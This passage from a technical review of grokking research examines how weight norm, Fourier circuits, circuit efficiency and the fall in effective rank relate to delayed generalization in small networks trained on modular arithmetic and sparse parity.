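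The study confirms Power and colleagues' finding that grokking does not require weight decay, but it is weaker evidence about the total norm because Thilak and colleagues tracked only the last layer's norm. The network tended to generalize when that norm stopped growing. With weight decay, it reached similar accuracy much sooner and without clear slingshots. They suggest that preventing uncontrolled growth of the norm may be the most important factor, which is closer to Omnigrok's explanation than one might expect from the rising norm.

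### Necessity and influence

A network can grok while its weight norm rises. Notsawo and colleagues, and Prakash and Martin, observed this in networks trained without weight decay. Kataria found that the norm fell in 14 networks, but all of them had weight decay, so they don't show that the norm must fall.

Shrinking weights could still speed up generalization in networks with weight decay, even if the networks in the counterexamples generalize in a different way. The counterexamples therefore do not rule out a role for the norm, although Golechha concludes that weight norms do not cause grokking. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which delayed generalization can occur without weight decay, but regularization changes the length of the delay and can determine whether the model ever reaches a given test performance.

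Truong and colleagues prove that generalization can lag behind memorization only if the weight norm is higher at memorization than after generalization. They point to 15 runs on sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends on whether a few chosen input bits contain an odd number of 1s. In those runs, the norm ended higher than it was at memorization, and generalization came without delay. The theorem assumes training with weight decay, so networks that grok without it do not contradict the theorem.

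Liu and colleagues found that the time their modular addition transformers took to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay over about two orders of magnitude, which is some evidence that the weight norm affects the timing. But the norm may act indirectly. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes grokking to the size of each update relative to the weights, which increases when the weights shrink. Changing the weight decay can't separate these explanations, so experiments that hold the norm fixed are more informative. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, a higher norm delayed grokking but didn't prevent it.

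Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, take an intermediate position, arguing that a falling norm is sufficient for grokking but not necessary. They observed that the norm usually starts to fall before test accuracy rises, on both MNIST and modular addition. They also prove that a network with a smaller norm is less sensitive to small changes in its input, as long as its loss surface does not become more sharply curved. It will therefore correctly classify test examples that are close enough to training examples.

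This reasoning suits images better than modular addition. The theorem covers only test examples within a distance of 1 from a training example. Tan and Huang encode each number as a list of 113 entries with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so two different pairs of numbers are always at least √2 apart. If distance is measured between these inputs, the theorem covers no test examples in modular addition, however small the norm becomes. The amount of data also limits what a smaller norm can achieve. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers at a range of fixed norms, generalization required about 25% of the table.

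### Layers and scale

The squared total norm is the sum of the layers' squared norms, so opposite changes in different layers can cancel. If the embedding's norm rises from 6 to 8 while the output layer's falls from 8 to 6, their combined norm stays at 10.

The total weight norm can also change without any change in the network's function. In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights and biases that feed into a hidden layer and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves every output the same. If both weight matrices start with a norm of 5, their combined norm rises from 7.1 to 10.3. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay gradually evens out such imbalances, but without decay they can persist. Liu and colleagues note that a network can also contain useless weights, which add to the norm without affecting the output.

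Cross-entropy loss makes it even harder to compare memorizing and generalizing solutions, because larger logits keep lowering the loss after every training answer is correct. In a ReLU network with two weight matrices and no biases, doubling all the weights quadruples the logits. Suppose a memorizing solution needs a norm of 50 to separate correct from incorrect answers by a certain margin, and a generalizing solution needs only 30. If training moves from the first to the second and then doubles the weights to quadruple the margin, the norm rises from 50 to 60 overall, even though the generalizing solution needs less norm for the same margin.

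Singh and colleagues present the rise in weight norm they observed as evidence against the theory that generalizing solutions reach the same loss with smaller weights than memorizing ones. Comparing norms at two points in training cannot refute that theory unless the loss is the same at both.

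## Memorizing and generalizing circuits read from the weights

The norm and the histogram measure the size of the weights but do not show what the network computes with them. Researchers have worked out how a trained network performs modular addition, so they can look for parts of that calculation in weights saved before the network generalized. They call a set of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation a circuit.

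### Addition with sines and cosines

Imagine the numbers 0 to p − 1 spread evenly around a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. Adding two of these angles and ignoring full turns gives the same result as adding modulo p. Nanda and colleagues found that their one-layer transformer calculates the sum in four steps:

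1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for a few frequencies.
2. Attention, which combines information from different input positions, and the layer of neurons after it multiply these values together to produce cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights combine these two values into cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct answer.
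4. The network adds up the results for all its frequencies to get the logit for c.

The second step relies on the angle-addition identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Take p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 5, so that w is about 51.4°. The embedding supplies cos(3w) = −0.901, sin(3w) = 0.434, cos(5w) = −0.223 and sin(5w) = −0.975. The identities then give

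(−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62

(0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78

These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, the angle of the number 1, which is the remainder when 3 + 5 is divided by 7. In the third step, the answer 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbors 0 and 2 each get 0.62, and the other four answers get scores below zero.

With p = 113, a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is 0.008, compared with 2 for the correct answer. An answer that is off by 16 still scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, so the network needs more frequencies to distinguish it from the correct answer.

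The circles are visible in the embedding weights. Each of the embedding's 128 dimensions has one weight for each of the 113 input numbers, and a Fourier transform splits these weights into waves of different frequencies. Before training, the random weights were spread over all 56 possible frequencies. After training, only six frequencies had substantial strength, and the later layers used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* reports a similar concentration in a transformer for arithmetic modulo 97, where the five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's Fourier energy.

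### Evidence that the network uses this method

Nanda and colleagues first checked how well the formulas fit the weights. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies, reproduced the map from neurons to logits with an error below 0.55% of its norm. Along each of these directions, the predicted cosine or sine of w(a + b) explained 93–98% of the variation in the neurons' activity. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation.

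A close fit can still leave out something the network needs, so they also deleted parts of the calculation. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while keeping only the key frequencies cut the test loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activity raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks.

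Other networks differ in the details. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares two known variants, called the clock and the pizza, and concludes that both perform an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, such as those that frequency 14 does not distinguish, and together the groups identify the answer.

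### Restricted and excluded loss

Knowing the key frequencies of the finished network, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much earlier versions of it relied on them. They wrote the logits for all pairs of inputs as a sum of waves and defined two losses. For the restricted loss, they kept only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, plus a constant. It is low when the generalizing circuit can solve the task without the rest of the network. For the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. Memorization should be spread over many frequencies, so the excluded loss stays low as long as the network relies on memorization. The two losses divide training into three stages:

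- **Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400).** Training loss and excluded loss fall together, while restricted loss stays high. The network fits its training pairs without using the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, but training loss and test loss stay flat. The network answers the same training pairs correctly while relying more and more on the generalizing circuit.
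- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** Test loss drops suddenly, restricted loss keeps falling, and the sum of squared weights falls sharply. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay removing what is left of the memorizing circuit.

To see how so much can change without affecting accuracy, suppose both circuits raise the correct logit on a training pair, but the memorizing circuit raises a wrong one on a test pair.

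| Memorizing circuit's contribution | Generalizing circuit's contribution | Lead of correct answer, training pair | Lead of correct answer, test pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 | −12 |
| 10 | 4 | 14 | −6 |
| 8 | 7 | 15 | −1 |
| 6 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 15 | 16 | 14 |

The network gets the training pair right in every row and the test pair wrong in the first three. Yet from the second row onward, the generalizing circuit alone would answer the test pair correctly. Restricted loss depends on the second column and excluded loss on the first, so both change while accuracy stays the same. The example oversimplifies test loss, which would fall steadily here but stayed flat when measured.

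The change is gradual, but the restricted loss fell faster once test loss began to drop. The measurements can only be made after training, since the key frequencies come from the finished network. In a run without weight decay, which never grokked, the excluded loss did not rise, so the generalizing circuit apparently never formed.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, repeated the measurements on 29 transformers that learned addition modulo 97. On average, the restricted loss had completed half of its fall about 1,970 steps before grokking onset, and the excluded loss had completed half of its rise about 1,030 steps before it. By then, test accuracy was already close to 60%. Nanda and colleagues, who timed their stages by test loss, placed the rise in excluded loss before cleanup. The order of events is the same in both studies, but in the newer one more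 of the change happens while test accuracy is visibly improving.

There is some evidence of similar continuity outside arithmetic. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that answer questions by combining two facts through an entity that links them. Both grokked and non-grokked networks recovered the linking entity in their middle layers. Later training gradually connected more of the memorized facts to this existing circuit.

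### Frequency concentration without generalization

A growing concentration of frequencies in the embedding is not a reliable sign that a network is about to generalize. Mehendale and Chopra saw concentration rise in all seven of their transformers that never grokked, and in five simpler networks trained on random labels. Their test recorded only whether concentration crossed a threshold above its earlier values, so networks that generalize may still reach higher levels. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) found that the time at which clear periodic structure appeared in the embedding did track how much a transformer configuration grokked.

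Some networks also generalize without this concentration. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay in several networks with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. These networks reached at least 99.6% test accuracy, but their embeddings were spread over many frequencies. On a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (fully concentrated), they scored between 0.19 and 0.26, while the one-layer networks with weight decay mostly scored above 0.6. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained 42 very small networks for each of the moduli 7 and 10, and found almost no correlation between embedding concentration and test accuracy. Periodicity in the outputs did predict accuracy, but this is partly circular because the correct answers to modular addition are also periodic.

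A reliable sign of structure may be a poor predictor of when a network will generalize. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) tracked a measure of emerging structure in 179 grokking runs on nine tasks, and the measure usually changed before the network generalized. But memorization preceded generalization by an even wider margin, as would anything else that changes while a network fits its training data. Within a task, when the structure appeared was only weakly related to when the network grokked. Restricted loss is more specific than these measures because it tests whether the key frequencies produce correct answers.

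### A sparse subnetwork replaces a dense one

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked for competing circuits among individual neurons. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples of sparse parity, a task in which only three of the 40 input bits determined the answer. At each point in training, they deleted neurons in order of incoming weight size, smallest first, for as long as the predictions stayed the same. The number of neurons needed fell by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped. The final subnetworks had 6 neurons in three runs and 8 in the other two.

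These sizes match known solutions. Three bits can form eight patterns, so a network can compute their parity with eight neurons, one per pattern. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six neurons. They suspect that the trained networks use something similar, but did not confirm this from the weights.

They then followed the surviving neurons back through training. Until shortly before the network generalized, these neurons had about the same average norm as the others. Their norm then grew rapidly while the rest shrank, and their predictions came to match those of the full network. Neurons that had been active during memorization grew slightly at first and then shrank. The total norm can therefore fall while the norm of the few surviving neurons grows rapidly.

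This change looks more abrupt than the long circuit formation in modular addition. But a neuron can shift its weights toward the three relevant bits without changing its norm, so the similar norms do not rule out earlier progress. The sparsity also does not carry over directly to modular addition. Most of the neurons in Nanda and colleagues' network took part in the final calculation, and only the frequencies were sparse.

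The dense network that dominates early on does more than store examples. In modular addition, Merrill and colleagues found that test accuracy on the plateau matched the share of test pairs the network could answer by swapping the two inputs and recalling a training pair. The network had learned that the order of the inputs doesn't matter, but not how to add them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the same pattern, with perfect accuracy on swapped training pairs and no correct answers on pairs that were new in both orders.

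### Pruning and transplants

If a particular subnetwork generalizes, a network that starts with only that subnetwork should spend less time on the plateau. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) tested this on addition modulo 67. They trained a network until it generalized, removed the smallest 60% of its weights, reset the rest to their initial values and retrained the network. Test accuracy rose at almost the same time as training accuracy. They call these subnetworks grokked tickets, after the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that large, randomly initialized networks contain small subnetworks that train well.

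The choice of weights mattered more than their number or size. Full networks rescaled to the same initial norm as the grokked tickets still generalized much later than the tickets did. Networks pruned to the same sparsity by standard methods before training did worse than the unpruned network. Subnetworks selected before the original network had generalized, at around epoch 25,000, did not fully generalize. The grokked tickets had periodic weights by epoch 2,000, when the weights of the unpruned network still looked random.

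Minegishi and colleagues then froze the weights of networks that had only memorized. They used an algorithm called edge-popup to learn from the training data which weights to remove. Test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 epochs, although no remaining weight had changed. Ordinary training with weight decay was faster, reaching 95% after 1,000 epochs.

Edge-popup may have created the generalizing circuit by choosing which weights to keep, rather than finding a circuit that already existed in the memorizing network. Researchers developed the method to find useful subnetworks in networks with random weights. Pruning untrained networks in the same way would show how much the memorized weights contributed.

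Transplanting an embedding can also shorten the plateau. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to modest test accuracy and used its embedding to initialize a larger one, which then generalized sooner. For one artificial task, they prove that the transplant removes the delay entirely. Without a transplant, the larger network therefore spends at least part of the plateau learning an embedding that could come from a weaker network.

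In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) paired transformers that had not yet grokked. Truong gave each network its partner's weight norm, kept the direction of its weights (their sizes relative to one another), and then continued training. In all 40 cases, the final frequencies resembled those of the network that supplied the direction. Replacing the direction with a random one, equally far from the original, did not have this effect.

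Combining one network's direction with another's norm multiplies all the weights of the first by a constant. The experiment therefore shows that a network's weights before generalization largely determine its final frequencies, and that rescaling the weights does not change those frequencies. This fits a circuit that grows during the plateau better than one that appears suddenly at the onset. The frequencies also kept changing after test accuracy rose, with the embedding completing half of its remaining change within a median of 350 steps and 90% within 1,250 to 1,850 steps.

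### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) try to explain why one circuit replaces another when both fit the training data. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. Larger logits reduce the cross-entropy loss, but larger weights increase the weight decay penalty, so training can lower the total loss by shifting weight from a less efficient circuit to a more efficient one.

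Their explanation requires a generalizing circuit that is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. They checked this in a simple model with two fixed lookup tables, one for each circuit, and let training adjust the strength of each. The model reproduced grokking when both conditions held. Test loss fell immediately when the two tables were equally fast to learn, and never fell when the generalizing table was less efficient.

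The theory does not explain why the generalizing circuit is slower to learn, and it is not always slower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) compares how long networks take to memorize and to generalize. The range of network sizes that consistently grokked narrowed as p increased. For p = 193, 197 and 199, no size tested produced a delay in all ten runs.

A memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows. It gets almost every new training example wrong until it stores that example, which takes additional weight. A generalizing circuit already gives the right answer, so it needs no change. Suppose that, to reach a certain logit, a memorizing circuit needs 0.5 units of squared norm per example and a generalizing circuit needs 900 units in total. The memorizing circuit then needs less squared norm than the generalizing one below 1,800 examples and more above. Varma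 and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size.

To measure the weight norm that memorizing and generalizing networks need to produce a given logit, the researchers trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on enough data that the sine and cosine components produced more than 95% of the size of the logits. The memorizing networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, but the generalizing networks did not. The results varied widely between runs, and some memorizing networks needed a smaller norm than some generalizing ones for the same logit.

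### Reversion and partial grokking

The critical dataset size led to an untested prediction that a network that has already generalized should revert to memorization if it continues training on too little data, because memorization is then the more efficient solution. Varma and colleagues trained transformers on the whole table for addition modulo 113 and then on small parts of it. When the part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell sharply to near zero, which they call ungrokking. The threshold was almost the same at every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because decay penalizes the memorizing and generalizing circuits by the same rule. Unlike late collapse, ungrokking requires a change in the training data.

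Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, about 12–16% of the table. At least six had generalized only partially by the end of training, including one with 83% test accuracy. This result supports the theory less strongly than the reversion experiment does, because the theory allows such mixtures but does not require them. Many other runs stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully, and Varma and colleagues expect that many of the partial cases would also have generalized fully with more training.

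One earlier result seems to conflict with a threshold that does not depend on weight decay. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 30% of the table for addition modulo 53, or about 840 pairs, the networks generalized with a decay of 5 but never with a decay of 1. The networks with weaker decay may have needed more time, in which case the two findings are compatible, because the theory allows decay to affect the speed of the transition.

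Grokking without weight decay is a larger problem, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that it makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent may also favor efficient circuits. Kaarel and Dmitry raise another difficulty in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*. Dmitry reports that when he and Nina Rimsky trained networks on modular addition, Adam and high learning rates favored generalization over memorization, even compared with longer training at a lower rate. A theory based only on the norm each circuit needs would not predict this. However, most of those networks generalized before they had fitted even half of their training data, so the experiments are better evidence about which solution training finds than about why generalization is delayed.

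## Singular values and the fall in rank

The sine and cosine method for modular addition needs only a few frequencies, so the weight matrices of a network that uses it can act in only a few directions, while a memorizing network needs more. Researchers can detect this difference from the singular values without knowing the frequencies in advance. In many networks, the effective rank of the weight matrices falls around the time of grokking, but researchers disagree about whether the fall causes generalization or results from it.

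### Low-rank truncation

Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into simple parts, one for each singular value:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the input's component along one direction vₖ, multiplies it by the singular value σₖ, and outputs the result along one direction uₖ. Low-rank truncation keeps only the parts with the r largest singular values. No other matrix of rank r is closer to the original.

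Deleting all but the largest singular value changes a matrix by 17% of its norm if the values are 10, 1, 1 and 1, but by 87% if all four are equal. If a network still works after this truncation, the deleted directions were unnecessary. Truncation also saves space, since a 128-by-512 matrix contains 65,536 numbers but its rank-13 factors contain only 8,320.

Low rank became a candidate cause of grokking partly because weight decay shrinks every direction of a weight matrix, while the loss gradient restores only those that help fit the data. Yunis and colleagues (2024) proposed that a network first memorizes its data and that weight decay then pushes it toward lower rank and so toward generalization. In a transformer trained on modular addition and a 12-layer network trained on MNIST, all the weight matrices became low-rank just as validation loss dropped. Neither change occurred without enough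 weight decay. This work became a chapter of Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*.

### The compressed size of a network

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues broadened the argument by treating low rank as one way for a network to be simple. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) had already linked grokking to falling complexity. DeMoss and colleagues start from the minimum description length principle, which favors the model with the smallest total number of bits needed to describe both the model and whatever it leaves unexplained in the data. A lookup table saves no bits by this standard. One-fifth of the table for addition modulo 113 contains about 2,550 answers, which take about 2.2 kilobytes to write down. A network that stores those answers must hold the same information, while a network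 that uses a rule can be described in fewer bits.

Compressing the saved weights directly doesn't reveal this, because most of what they contain is noise left over from random initialization and training. DeMoss and colleagues remove the noise first:

1. They truncate each weight matrix, keeping enough directions to retain a chosen share of the sum of its singular values.
2. They round the remaining numbers to multiples of a chosen step.
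3. They accept the simplified network only if its training loss differs from the original by less than a set tolerance.
4. They compress the accepted network with bzip2, a standard file compressor, and search for the share and step that give the smallest file.

The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from direct compression. In transformers trained on four arithmetic operations modulo 113, the compressed size rose as the network memorized its data and fell as it generalized. Networks trained without regularization never generalized, and their compressed size stayed large. Truncation was essential for detecting the rise and fall in the addition and subtraction networks trained with ordinary weight decay, where it did not appear with rounding alone.

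The main results use a generous tolerance of 1 in the cross-entropy loss. At that tolerance, compression could remove so much detail from a network with almost no training loss that it would give the correct answer a typical probability of only 37%. The rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances. But the compressed sizes are too large to guarantee good performance on new data. By the formula that DeMoss and colleagues use, a network trained on 2,550 pairs would have to fit into about 640 bytes for the guarantee to mean anything, and none of the networks compressed to that size.

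They also used the measure in training by adding 0.1 times the spectral entropy to the loss. Spectral entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank, so the penalty depends only on how evenly a matrix's singular values are spread, not on their overall size.

DeMoss and colleagues write that their method causes grokking, but they tested the penalty only in combination with random noise in the weights and AdamW weight decay of 1. Every regularized network grokked, including those with weight decay alone, so it remains an open question whether the penalty can induce grokking by itself. The combination did produce the lowest effective rank and the smallest compressed size.

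### Low-rank penalties without weight decay

Notsawo and colleagues tested this more cleanly by replacing weight decay in the modular addition network described earlier with a penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The network memorized its data and generalized later, and a weaker penalty or a lower learning rate lengthened the delay.

They prove a general result that explains this pattern. At first the loss gradient dominates, and the weights settle at a nearby solution that fits the training data. Once that gradient is small, the penalty slowly moves the weights toward a low-penalty solution. This takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(αβ), where α is the learning rate and β is the strength of the penalty. The network generalizes at the end only if low-penalty solutions generalize.

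Penalties on squared weights and on absolute weights had the same effect on modular addition as the nuclear-norm penalty. All three penalties fall when every weight shrinks by the same factor, so the success of the nuclear-norm penalty does not show that lower rank was responsible. Low rank clearly mattered in a simpler problem, where the correct answer was a low-rank matrix. A shallow model needed the nuclear-norm penalty to generalize on that problem, while deeper linear models generalized without any penalty.

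In *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, Li (2026) tried to separate rank from size. The transformer normalizes its queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to decide which positions to combine. Multiplying a query or key matrix by a constant therefore does not change the output, so ordinary weight decay cannot simplify what the matrix does. Li's alternative subtracts the same amount from every singular value. If the values are 10 and 1, halving both leaves the effective rank at 1.36, but subtracting 0.9 from both lowers it to 1.06.

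With 40% of the table for addition modulo 97, test accuracy passed 95% within 3,000 steps under this low-rank decay. With ordinary weight decay it was still below 50%. The rank of the query and key matrices fell from about 35 to about 3 in the first 500 steps, compared with about 25 under ordinary decay. (Li used stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value.)

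This is suggestive, but Li acknowledges that the draft does not establish a causal link and that the results need repeating with more random starting points. The strongest weight decay in the comparison was 0.05, a twentieth of what Nanda and colleagues used, so ordinary decay may have been too weak. The speed of the fall is also puzzling, because Li scales each low-rank step to the size of an ordinary decay step. At a typical learning rate of 0.001, even the strongest setting would move a matrix by only about 2.5% of its norm in 500 steps. Something else probably contributed, and Li reports that the optimizer tends to lower rank even without regularization.

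### When the rank falls

Mehendale and Chopra did the most detailed study of timing. They trained 30 one-layer transformers on 30% of the table for addition modulo 97, with a weight decay of 1, and 29 of them grokked within 25,000 steps. All 29 had fitted their training data by step 250, but the grokking onset varied from step 6,500 to step 21,000. This range makes it possible to tell whether the fall in rank follows memorization or generalization. If it followed memorization, the rank would fall at about the same step in every run.

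Random initial weights complicate the measurement because they spread over all directions. Weight decay removes 98% of them by step 4,000. This alone lowers the effective rank of the matrix that feeds the transformer's hidden neurons to about 60% of its starting value, whether or not the network later generalizes. Mehendale and Chopra therefore looked only at changes after step 4,000.

In grokking runs, the effective rank then dropped a second time. The drop was steepest about 900 steps after the onset, whether the onset came early or late (correlation 0.99). This measure was defined on the first 15 networks and gave almost the same result on 15 new ones. From step 4,000 to the end of training, effective rank fell by 60% on average in the networks that grokked, and by 15–23% in seven that memorized without grokking. Six of those seven had weaker weight decay than the grokking runs. The seventh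 had the same weight decay, and its effective rank fell by only 15%.

The pattern is similar when networks are compared at the same step. At step 12,500, an average of 32 directions accounted for 99% of the matrix's squared norm in the 20 networks that had already grokked. The figure was 72 in the nine that would grok later and 86 in the one that never grokked. Training time and weight decay were the same in all 30 runs, so neither can explain these differences.

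The second drop in rank started on average about 1,900 steps before the onset of generalization (95% test accuracy), when test accuracy was around 34%, and it was 37% complete by the onset. In 28 of the 29 networks, it started after test accuracy had first reached 10%, so some generalization had already begun. This is evidence against the fall in rank triggering generalization, but the fall may still help accuracy rise from 34% to 95%.

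Mehendale and Chopra also studied a simpler network with one layer of 128 hidden neurons, trained with squared error. It fitted its training data at about step 9,100 and grokked at about step 12,600. Its effective rank rose slightly throughout this period and began to fall only around step 19,000, when test accuracy was already 100%. The fall came after the onset of grokking in all 45 runs, which covered multiplication as well as addition with two different moduli. The fall was about 10%, much smaller than in the transformers.

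The constant ε in AdamW's denominator caused this late fall. By then, most gradients were so small that ε was larger than the typical gradient size, and dividing by ε = 10⁻⁸ turned a learning rate of 0.001 into an effective rate of 100,000. Effective rank fell because the strong directions grew while the weaker half barely changed. The largest singular value roughly doubled between steps 20,000 and 100,000. When Mehendale and Chopra raised ε to 10⁻⁶ at step 20,000, the effective rank did not fall and test accuracy stayed at 100%.

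Weight decay had the opposite effect to what the low-rank account predicts. The simpler network grokked at about the same step with or without it, but its rank fell by 15% without weight decay and by only 0.5% with a weight decay of 0.1. A fall in rank is therefore not necessary for this network to generalize.

Studies of two language-like tasks, processing nested brackets (Dyck) and translating commands into sequences of actions (SCAN), also place much of the change after generalization. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracked the singular values of the query matrix. In a Dyck network, the largest fell from 1.39 to 1.24 by step 20,000, while the second largest fell from 1.36 to below 0.001. The gap between them was still small when the network grokked and kept growing long afterwards, so the paper treats it as a consequence of grokking. *Spectral Edge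 Dynamics* (2026) reports that such a gap opened in all six grokking runs on these tasks and in none of six controls. But the controls had no weight decay, which may by itself explain the difference.

A query matrix can also have low rank for reasons unrelated to generalization. In the modular addition transformers of Mehendale and Chopra, the query matrix had rank 4 in every run, including those that never grokked. The network has four attention heads and reads its answer at the equals sign, so each head uses only one query.

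### Directions that the network uses

Effective rank describes a matrix, but the network may not use every direction in it. Mehendale and Chopra therefore truncated the matrices to find the smallest number of directions that kept 99% of test accuracy and the smallest number that kept the network's outputs within 10% of their original values.

The accuracy count can fall even when the network uses as many directions as before. Suppose the correct answer leads the best wrong answer by 0.1, and deleting a weak direction cuts that lead by 0.2. The answer becomes wrong, so the direction counts as necessary. If further training widens the lead to 0.5, the same deletion leaves the answer correct, and the direction no longer counts even though it contributes just as much to the outputs.

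In the squared-error network, the accuracy count for the first layer fell from about 110 to 65 of 128 directions between steps 12,500 and 20,000, while the median lead of the correct answer grew from about 0.1 to 0.47. The output count did not fall, although the drop in the accuracy count looks like a large simplification. The output count was 122 both before the onset and at step 20,000, and 127 at the end of training, compared with 116 for an untrained network. The accuracy count later rose to 89 while effective rank was falling.

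The 10% limit partly explains why the output count stayed so high. The squared-error targets contain every frequency equally, so removing one frequency from a network that matches them changes its outputs by about 14%. Such a network must keep every frequency to stay within the limit, however it computes the sum. When Mehendale and Chopra trained the same network with cross-entropy, which has no fixed targets, the output count fell to between 70 and 81, but long after the onset.

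In the transformers, the output count fell during the transition. The network needed 27–53 directions, depending on the matrix, three thousand steps before the onset and 8–13 by the end of training. Mehendale and Chopra call this narrowing subspace crystallization. Networks that never grokked narrowed slowly and ended with counts two to nine times those of the networks that did.

The final number of directions fits the sine and cosine method, because the embeddings used about four frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine, which makes about eight directions. The choice of directions also matters, since keeping the 13 strongest directions of the matrix that feeds the hidden neurons preserved 99.8% of test accuracy, while keeping 13 random ones preserved only 12.5%.

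For this matrix, the output count had fallen halfway about 860 steps before the onset, while the excluded loss was rising during cleanup. Effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after the onset. The outputs therefore stopped depending on most directions well before the matrix lost them. Weight decay could explain the lag, since over those 1,770 steps it would shrink a direction that the gradient no longer maintained to about 17% of its original size. If so, much of the fall in effective rank is the gradual shrinking of directions that the outputs no longer depend on.

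The loss measure of DeMoss and colleagues may have the same weakness as the accuracy count. When the correct answers outscore the others by a wider margin, a network can lose more detail before its training loss rises by 1. Part of the fall in compressed size could therefore reflect growing margins.

### Rank caps and the factorized control

If low rank drove generalization, a network with low-rank matrices from the start should grok sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a weight matrix W as a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, which limits the rank of W to r. They trained five transformers at each setting, capping the rank of either the input matrix of the hidden neurons or the embedding.

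Training A and B is different from training W directly, even if r is large enough to impose no limit. Each update to A depends on the current B, and weight decay on the two matrices acts like a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, because

‖A‖² + ‖B‖² ≥ 2‖AB‖\*

where ‖·‖ is the weight norm of a matrix and ‖·‖\* is its nuclear norm. To account for these effects, Mehendale and Chopra compared each capped network with a control that used the same product but had no cap.

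In the simpler network, this control showed that factorization sped up grokking and the rank cap slowed it down. The network normally grokked at about step 12,500. With its first layer written as a product and no cap on rank, it grokked at step 1,700, more than seven times sooner. Capping the product at rank 32 delayed grokking to step 4,100. Without the control, the capped network's improvement over the original would have looked like a benefit of low rank.

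The transformers gave the following results. The average onset includes only the runs that grokked within 25,000 steps.

| Capped matrix | Maximum rank | Runs that grokked | Average onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | – | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| Input to hidden neurons | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| Input to hidden neurons | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| Input to hidden neurons | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
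| Input to hidden neurons | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| Input to hidden neurons | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| Embedding | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| Embedding | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Embedding | 16 | 0 of 5 | – |
| Embedding | 8 | 0 of 5 | – |

Networks evidently need more directions to reach the grokked solution during training than to represent it afterwards. A grokked network uses roughly 13 directions in the input matrix, yet two of the five runs failed to grok when that matrix's rank was capped at 16. Rank caps on the embedding prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs, although the finished solution needs only about eight directions there.

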